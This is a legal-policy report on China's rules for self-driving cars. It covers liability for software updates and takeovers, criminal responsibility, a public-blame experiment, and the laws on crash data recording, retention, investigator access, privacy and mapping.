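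**Software updates.** Under the same article, a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that did not exist when the product entered circulation. This is sensible for a brake pad, but a manufacturer can introduce a fault into a car's software years later, or repair one remotely. By the end of 2024, manufacturers in China had carried out 19 recalls through remote updates, covering 4.068 million vehicles, according to *Liability for Autonomous Vehicle Torts*. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* argues that this defence, too, must take account of updates and learning. One simple solution would be to treat each update as a new release, so that the manufacturer is liable for defects present after the latest update. An owner who had refused a safety update could then bear part of the loss.

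### Takeover

Takeovers are the hardest cases for liability schemes that depend on whether the automated system was active. In a hypothetical case, someone borrows a Level 3 car and lets it drive on an expressway. The car fails to recognise a road worker and requests a takeover. The driver takes the wheel and hits the worker two seconds later.

| Position | Who pays the worker beyond compulsory insurance | Who bears the loss in the end |
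|---|---|---|
| Motor accident liability with recourse | The driver | The manufacturer, if the driver proves that a defect caused the crash |
| Product liability while the system is active | The driver, if the moment of impact counts; the manufacturer, if the moment when the danger arose counts | The same party, unless both contributed |
| Owner or manager liability | The owner | The manufacturer, if the owner proves that a defect caused the crash |
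| Insurance or a fund | The insurer or fund | Whoever the insurer or fund can recover from |

A court needs to be able to divide the loss between driver and manufacturer. If it looked only at the moment of impact, it would be unfair to the driver and would reward a manufacturer whose system hands over control just before a crash. If it looked only at when the danger arose, it would excuse a driver who had ample time and steered badly. Chinese courts have divided the loss in cases where careless driving and a defective product both contributed. In a 2018 case from Huzhou that Shen reports, an electric bicycle was heavier and faster than the standard allowed, and its manual did not warn of this. The court assigned 80 percent of the liability to the rider, who had hit a pedestrian, and 20 percent to the producer.

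Zheng Fei, the government adviser on the draft's autonomous-driving provisions, told Yicai that the draft leaves the legal nature of takeover unclear. It does not specify how long a takeover may last or how well the human must perform it, so responsibility is hard to assign if the danger arose while the system was driving. Zheng told Sixth Tone that the problem also exists when control passes from the human to the system, and that carmakers can deactivate their systems. Zheng expects implementing regulations to fill the gap. They could treat the system as still driving for a fixed number of seconds after a takeover request, unless the human does something clearly dangerous.

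Pi compares taking over in an emergency to grabbing the reins from a coachman who is about to faint. Pi argues that a duty to take over "immediately" does not account for what people can do, and that a driver who cannot manage it should be allowed to wait until the car has stopped itself. Zhang Li, a law professor, told Yicai that the car should monitor the driver, slow down or pull over if the driver has fallen asleep, and keep warning the driver as the car nears the limits of its designed operating conditions.

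Zhang also wants the law to impose duties on users who get around those limits. In a commentary for Legal Daily, *让自动驾驶在法治轨道行稳致远* (2026), Zhang describes the draft's principle as liability for whoever leads the driving. The draft's ban on unauthorised changes would not apply to a driver who fools a monitoring camera without altering the system. A duty not to defeat safety limits would cover this and give the manufacturer a fair defence when the user caused the danger.

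### Criminal liability

A person who owes compensation for a crash is not necessarily subject to criminal punishment. Under Article 133 of the Criminal Law, a person commits the offence of causing a traffic accident only if they break traffic rules and thereby cause a serious crash.

Pi argues that this offence does not fit a car that is driving itself, because the manufacturer built the car but did not drive it, and the passenger did not control it. A Level 3 driver who fails to take over has neglected a safety task, which in Pi's view is different from driving badly. Unless traffic law creates a duty to take over, this failure could at most amount to another negligence offence. A driver who takes over but cannot prevent the crash commits no crime. A driver who makes the harm worse should be criminally liable only for the additional harm, and should be treated more leniently.

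The offence of making products that fail safety standards lacked a suitable standard in 2022, and Pi feared that a lax one would let manufacturers treat deaths as a business cost. Pi therefore proposes that manufacturers be required to monitor and maintain their systems for the whole life of the car and to intervene remotely in an emergency. A serious refusal to do so would be a crime. In *论人工智能缺陷产品生产者的刑事责任* (2020), Huang Chenchen would similarly require producers to disable or repair dangerous products remotely after sale, but would excuse defects that nobody could have discovered.

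Wei Chao (2024) argues in *Criminal Liability for Traffic Accidents Caused by Autonomous Vehicles* that existing offences can apply to manufacturers. Wei considers only Level 5 cars that work as programmed. In Wei's view, the user helps cause the crash by starting the car and choosing the trip, but cannot foresee that the car will break traffic rules because the user may rely on the manufacturer's promise that it will obey them. The user can no longer rely on that promise if they know the car may break the rules, ignore a maintenance warning or, as Zheng Zhifeng argued in 2018, switch the system on in unsuitable conditions.

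The manufacturer is criminally negligent if a reasonable alternative design would have prevented a foreseeable harm. Some scholars object that nobody can foresee the decisions of an opaque algorithm. Wei answers that experts can increasingly explain such systems, and that negligence requires foresight of the danger but not of every step leading to the crash. A manufacturer that sells a system it cannot explain is taking a risk with other people's lives. But if the manufacturer met the relevant standards and could not have avoided the harm, the law treats the remaining danger as a permitted risk.

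Wei tests this on a car that fails to distinguish a pedestrian in white from a bright sky, an example drawn from a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. Tesla improved its software afterwards, and Wei concludes that the technology to prevent the crash was already available. The quick repair is good evidence that Tesla could fix the flaw, but weaker evidence that it should have found the flaw before the crash. The Tesla also had only Level 2 assistance, whereas Wei's argument concerns Level 5.

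Wei is right that a good overall safety record does not excuse a careless design, but does not say who inside the company should be punished. Pi's proposal identifies a clearer wrong, because a company that knows of a danger and refuses to act has made a decision that investigators can trace. Since 2022, rule-makers have produced GB 44721-2026, which supplies part of what Pi found missing. The draft's provisions on takeover are incomplete, so the Level 3 driver's position remains unsettled.

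### Whom the public blames

Members of the public are less willing than Wei to clear the user of responsibility. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) ran six experiments in China and one in South Korea, with 2,668 participants in total. Participants read about a vehicle that injured a pedestrian. The occupant, who could not control the vehicle, was either the owner of a fully automated car or a passenger in a robotaxi or an ordinary taxi. In most of the experiments, participants divided ten points of responsibility between the occupant and another party, such as the manufacturer or the taxi driver.

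Participants assigned more responsibility to people in driverless cars than to taxi passengers. Across the five pooled experiments, the difference was 1.07 standard deviations for owners and 0.67 for robotaxi passengers. It persisted when participants imagined themselves as the occupant. When the person was still waiting for the vehicle to arrive, only the private owner received more blame than a taxi passenger.

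Participants thought that people in driverless cars should have foreseen the consequences of using one, which explained part of the difference. They did not think that these people had more control. Passengers in the ordinary taxi may also have been blamed less because there was a human driver to blame. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the pattern held when participants rated the occupant separately instead of dividing points.

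These results matter for public acceptance because people may avoid driverless cars if they expect others to blame them for a crash. The experiments measured reactions to short invented stories. They do not show who ought to be liable, because they did not examine who could have prevented the harm, who could pay for it or who could prove what happened. Zhai, Wang and Liu warn against turning their participants' judgements directly into legal rules, and suggest insurance and public discussion to reduce the blame on users.

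## What self-driving cars must record, protect and disclose

The outcome of a dispute over a crash often depends on whether the system was driving, when it requested a takeover and what the human did next. Chinese rules require companies to keep the car's data on these events and hand them to investigators. Other rules restrict what the car's cameras and sensors may collect, because they also record passengers, passers-by and sometimes military sites.

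### The driving data recorder

A mandatory national standard for driving data recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide prepared partly with language models, describes it as covering both event data and operational data about how the automated system is running. An older standard, GB 39732-2020, covers event data recorders, which capture crashes and are mainly for passenger cars.

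A recorder that saved data only after a collision would miss many traffic violations, such as running a red light without hitting anything. Under Article 97 of the draft Road Traffic Safety Law, a manufacturer that denies the system was involved would have to prove that it wasn't. Both the police and the manufacturer therefore need a log of when the system was on, even for trips without a collision.

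In August 2026, four national agencies launched a one-year enforcement campaign that includes checking whether carmakers keep complete records for investigations.

### How long the data last

Local rules give more specific figures. Under Article 37 of Shenzhen's regulations, as adopted in 2022, a car must record its position, operating status and driving mode, plus video from inside and outside, covering at least the 90 seconds before a crash or failure. This data must be kept for at least 30 days. After a crash involving a driverless car, the owner and manager must also save information about the crash. Shenzhen amended the regulations in May 2026. The new text took effect on 1 July and prevails wherever it differs from the 2022 wording.

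Thirty days is a short time to keep the data, since an injured person ordinarily has three years to sue, and a driver who compensates the victim first may seek recourse even later. Unless someone secures the data in the first month, it may be gone before anyone brings a claim.

Beijing's regulations contain no such figures. Companies must upload operating data to a city platform, and those running road pilots must also store operating information and send it to the transport department, in both cases under more detailed rules. Unlike Shenzhen's 2022 text, Beijing's regulations also give individuals access to data. Article 39 requires companies to let owners and managers look up the car's operating data, and to let users see data on any crash or fault that occurred while they were using it. A driver facing a claim could therefore see the record without waiting for the police or a court to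 obtain it.

Data from test vehicles must often be stored for longer. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists local rules under the national road-test framework, including those of Xinjiang and the city of Jining, that also require 90 seconds of data but set a minimum storage period of one year. Yantai's rules for low-speed driverless vehicles also require data from the 30 seconds after the crash.

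Reporting deadlines vary too. In Shenzhen's Pingshan district, a company must report a crash within twelve hours, or within one hour if the consequences are serious. Shanghai allows 24 hours for events such as an injury or an airbag deployment, but the company must suspend the activity at once and submit an analysis within five days. Beijing's regulations require the driver or safety staff to tell the traffic police "promptly", and the company must supply an account or analysis if the authorities ask. The industry ministry is also drafting a mandatory standard for sending safety-event data from cars and company platforms to a national platform, which could make reporting more uniform.

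### From the car to the investigator

Article 98 of the *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)* would let the traffic police retrieve a car's data after a crash while the automated function was active. If the data or the car needs expert examination, the police would have to commission a qualified institution. The manufacturer, the importer or a company acting for them would have to cooperate.

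Requiring that the function was active could have excluded systems that switch off just before impact. Article 87 avoids this by letting the police obtain on-board electronic data in traffic crashes generally.

Article 100 requires manufacturers to follow the Civil Code and the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information when they collect, store or transmit vehicle data. They must also give the traffic police the data needed for registration, traffic management, violations and crash investigations. For an imported car, the importer must appoint a suitable entity in China to carry out these duties, so investigators don't have to seek records from a head office abroad. "Traffic management" is a broad purpose, and the article does not limit how much data the police may request for it, but Article 107 requires the police to keep personal information confidential.

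Neither Article 98 nor Article 100 sets a retention period or requires tamper-proof storage. Article 103, which covers the rules that ministries still have to write, does not mention data. Zheng Fei, the government adviser, told Sixth Tone that carmakers could tamper with their systems after a crash to avoid liability, and that the rules on storage periods and tampering need clarification. This concern is reasonable because the company holding the crash record may also be a defendant in the case.

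Courts already have some power to obtain the data. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on disputes involving artificial intelligence, which leaves compensation for crashes to existing law. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the opinion also lets judges order manufacturers, sellers, operators or anyone else who controls the data to produce true and complete records needed to establish the cause of a crash. This power covers driver assistance as well as automated driving. Under the general rules of civil evidence, if a party refuses without good reason to produce evidence it controls, the judge may accept the other side's account of what that evidence would show.

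### Two seconds before impact

In a hypothetical case, a Level 3 car is driving itself along an expressway at 80 kilometres an hour. A motorist is standing beside a broken-down vehicle ahead. The automated system disengages about 44 metres from the motorist, two seconds before the car hits them.

When a log shows that the system was off at the moment of impact, the driver may have braked, overriding a system that was about to steer clear. Or the system may have recognised the danger too late and left the driver two seconds to deal with it. Investigators need several records with synchronised times to tell which happened.

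| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Driving mode, with the time and cause of each change | Whether the driver or the system ended automated driving |
| Takeover request, with its time and form | How much warning the driver received |
| Steering and pedal inputs, and video of the driver | When and how the driver responded |
| Speed, and commands to the brakes and steering | What the system did before it disengaged |
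| Outside video and sensor detections | When the danger was visible, and whether the system detected it |
| Software version | Which system experts should test |

Ji Xuehong, head of an automotive industry research centre at North China University of Technology, gave a similar list to Liu Xi of National Business Daily in August 2026. Ji wants future rules to require records of the car's operating state, whether the system was active, when the driver took over, the speed, and the signals to the brakes and other actuators, all protected against alteration. Cui Shuang's article in Science and Technology Daily that month adds sensor results, the system's decisions and the software version. Shenzhen's Article 37 names driving mode and video, but not the takeover request or the software version.

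Ninety seconds of data would cover the whole sequence if the recorder keeps running after the system disengages. If the recorder stopped when the system did, it would miss the last two seconds, which contain most of the driver's response.

Missing records harm the injured motorist least, because the motorist does not have to prove fault. In the national pilots, the operating company must also carry at least 5 million yuan of accident liability insurance per car, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's 2025 report on smart-car risks, *智能汽车风控全景报告*.

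The driver has much more to lose if there is no mode log. A driver seeking recourse in Shenzhen may be unable to show that the system was driving, let alone that it was defective. In a dispute over a violation under the draft, the manufacturer loses if the system was clearly active but the other records are missing, because it cannot meet its burden of proof.

A missing record can therefore help a manufacturer in a compensation claim and hurt it in a dispute over a violation. The rule on withheld evidence reduces the manufacturer's advantage in compensation claims, but a company that deleted the data after keeping it for the required 30 days has a better excuse than one that refuses to produce it.

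Ji argues that the party with more information should carry more of the burden of proof, since consumers and drivers usually cannot obtain the full data. Carmakers could still defend themselves by using the same data to show that a driver ignored a takeover request or used the system outside its designed operating conditions. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, told Cui that the draft's rule on violations already shifts some of the pressure to the companies.

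Xinjiang's test rules of September 2026 go further than the draft. According to their official explanation, a manufacturer must also prove any claim that the harm in a crash was unrelated to automated driving. A court might not follow the rules on this point, because a regional normative document is a weak basis for changing national rules of proof.

Ji's argument is strongest when a company cannot produce data it was required to keep. A court could then presume that the system was driving and that its failure caused the crash. The argument is weaker if the company hands over everything and the cause is still unclear, because the company then has no information advantage to correct.

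### Limits on collection

The records that would help this driver include video of the driver's face and of everyone the car passed. The main national limits on such collection are in the trial provisions on automotive data security, which five departments issued in 2021 and took effect that October. The provisions encourage companies to process data inside the car unless there is a real need to send it out, leave collection off by default on each trip unless the driver chooses otherwise, use cameras and radar no more precise than the function needs, and anonymise data as far as possible. If a car films people outside for safety reasons and the company cannot get their consent, it must anonymise the images before they leave the car, for example by masking faces.

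Stricter duties apply to "important data", meaning data whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the public interest or the rights of individuals or organisations. It includes traffic and location data around military sites and government offices, outside video that shows faces or number plates, and personal information about more than 100,000 people. Much of what a self-driving car films on an ordinary street is therefore important data. Companies must store important data in China, assess the risks and report to the authorities every year. When the consultation draft appeared, Duan, Wang and Cai (2021), lawyers at Han Kun, predicted that its principles would greatly change how carmakers design data processing in their cars.

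The cities add their own limits on data collection. Beijing lets companies collect only data related to driving and traffic safety, and Shenzhen similarly prohibits using cars to collect unrelated information.

Data collection cannot be off by default for a mandatory crash recorder. A draft national standard on vehicle data security, published in October 2026 and open for comment until 19 December, may clarify where that default applies. Its annexes set out which personal information is necessary, how to identify important data and when a company does not need consent. The standard would replace a recommended one, GB/T 44464-2024, and become mandatory in July 2028. The 2021 provisions remain in place alongside it.

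### Maps and foreign servers

Under a July 2024 notice from China's Ministry of Natural Resources, a car that collects coordinates, street images or point clouds (three-dimensional measurements, usually from a laser scanner) is surveying and mapping. Maps for automated cars count as navigation maps, which only licensed organisations may produce. Zhong Lun notes that China's 2024 list of restrictions on foreign investment bars foreign companies from this work.

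A carmaker without a licence must therefore work with a company that has one. Article 41 of Beijing's regulations allows this arrangement but requires companies to stop unlicensed outsiders from using their cars to gather geographic data. Since 1 October 2026, Shanghai has required geographic data that cars collect for navigation or map-making to go directly to a licensed map-maker. Two mandatory national standards on the security of location data will follow in October 2027.

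Sending data abroad is even harder. Shenzhen's Article 47 requires servers in China and prohibits transfers abroad without approval, while Beijing refers companies to the national rules. Eight national agencies issued new guidelines on exports of automotive data in January 2026. Under these guidelines, viewing data stored in China from abroad counts as an export, so an engineer in Germany who opens a crash file on a server in Shanghai may be exporting it. Depending on the data, the company may need a government security assessment, a standard contract or a certification, though there are nine categories of exemption. The official explanation sets out 51 criteria for identifying important data. Free-trade zones have their own lists, and Beijing's 2024 list includes data used to train self-driving models.

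### Enough evidence, less surveillance

Legal scholars were working on the tension between evidence and privacy before the draft appeared. Zheng Ge's article *数据法治与未来交通*, in the journal China Law Review, covers the governance of autonomous-driving data. In *数据驱动时代的数据隐私保护* (2020), Xie Zhengshan argues that privacy law overestimates people's ability to manage their own data. Xie would make carmakers trustees of the personal data they hold, with duties of loyalty and care like those of someone who manages another person's money.

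Treating companies as trustees of data suits passengers, who cannot realistically negotiate over every sensor. It works less well for crash evidence, because a carmaker can hardly be a loyal trustee of data that may prove its own product defective. Passers-by also have no relationship with the company that could support a trustee's duty.

*比较法视角下的我国“车联网”数据治理路径选择* (Zhao Haile, 2021) instead proposes sorting data by sensitivity. Sensitive information would get the highest protection, while companies could share other personal information under graded safeguards. Export reviews and limits on foreign investment would address national security. This approach is hard to apply to video of a driver's face in the last seconds before a crash, which is both highly sensitive and some of the best evidence available.

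Treating data from around a crash differently from data on ordinary driving would help to preserve evidence while protecting privacy. Proving fault requires a few minutes of detailed data, kept for years and locked against changes, perhaps with a copy held outside the company. Most of the privacy risk comes from the thousands of uneventful hours, for which a simple log of when the system was on would usually be enough. A car could continuously overwrite its video and save it only after a crash, a failure or an abrupt takeover. Shenzhen's 90-second rule already resembles this, apart from its short storage period. Such a rule would not limit the video that companies collect to train their systems, which needs separate limits because companies use it to develop products rather than to prove fault.
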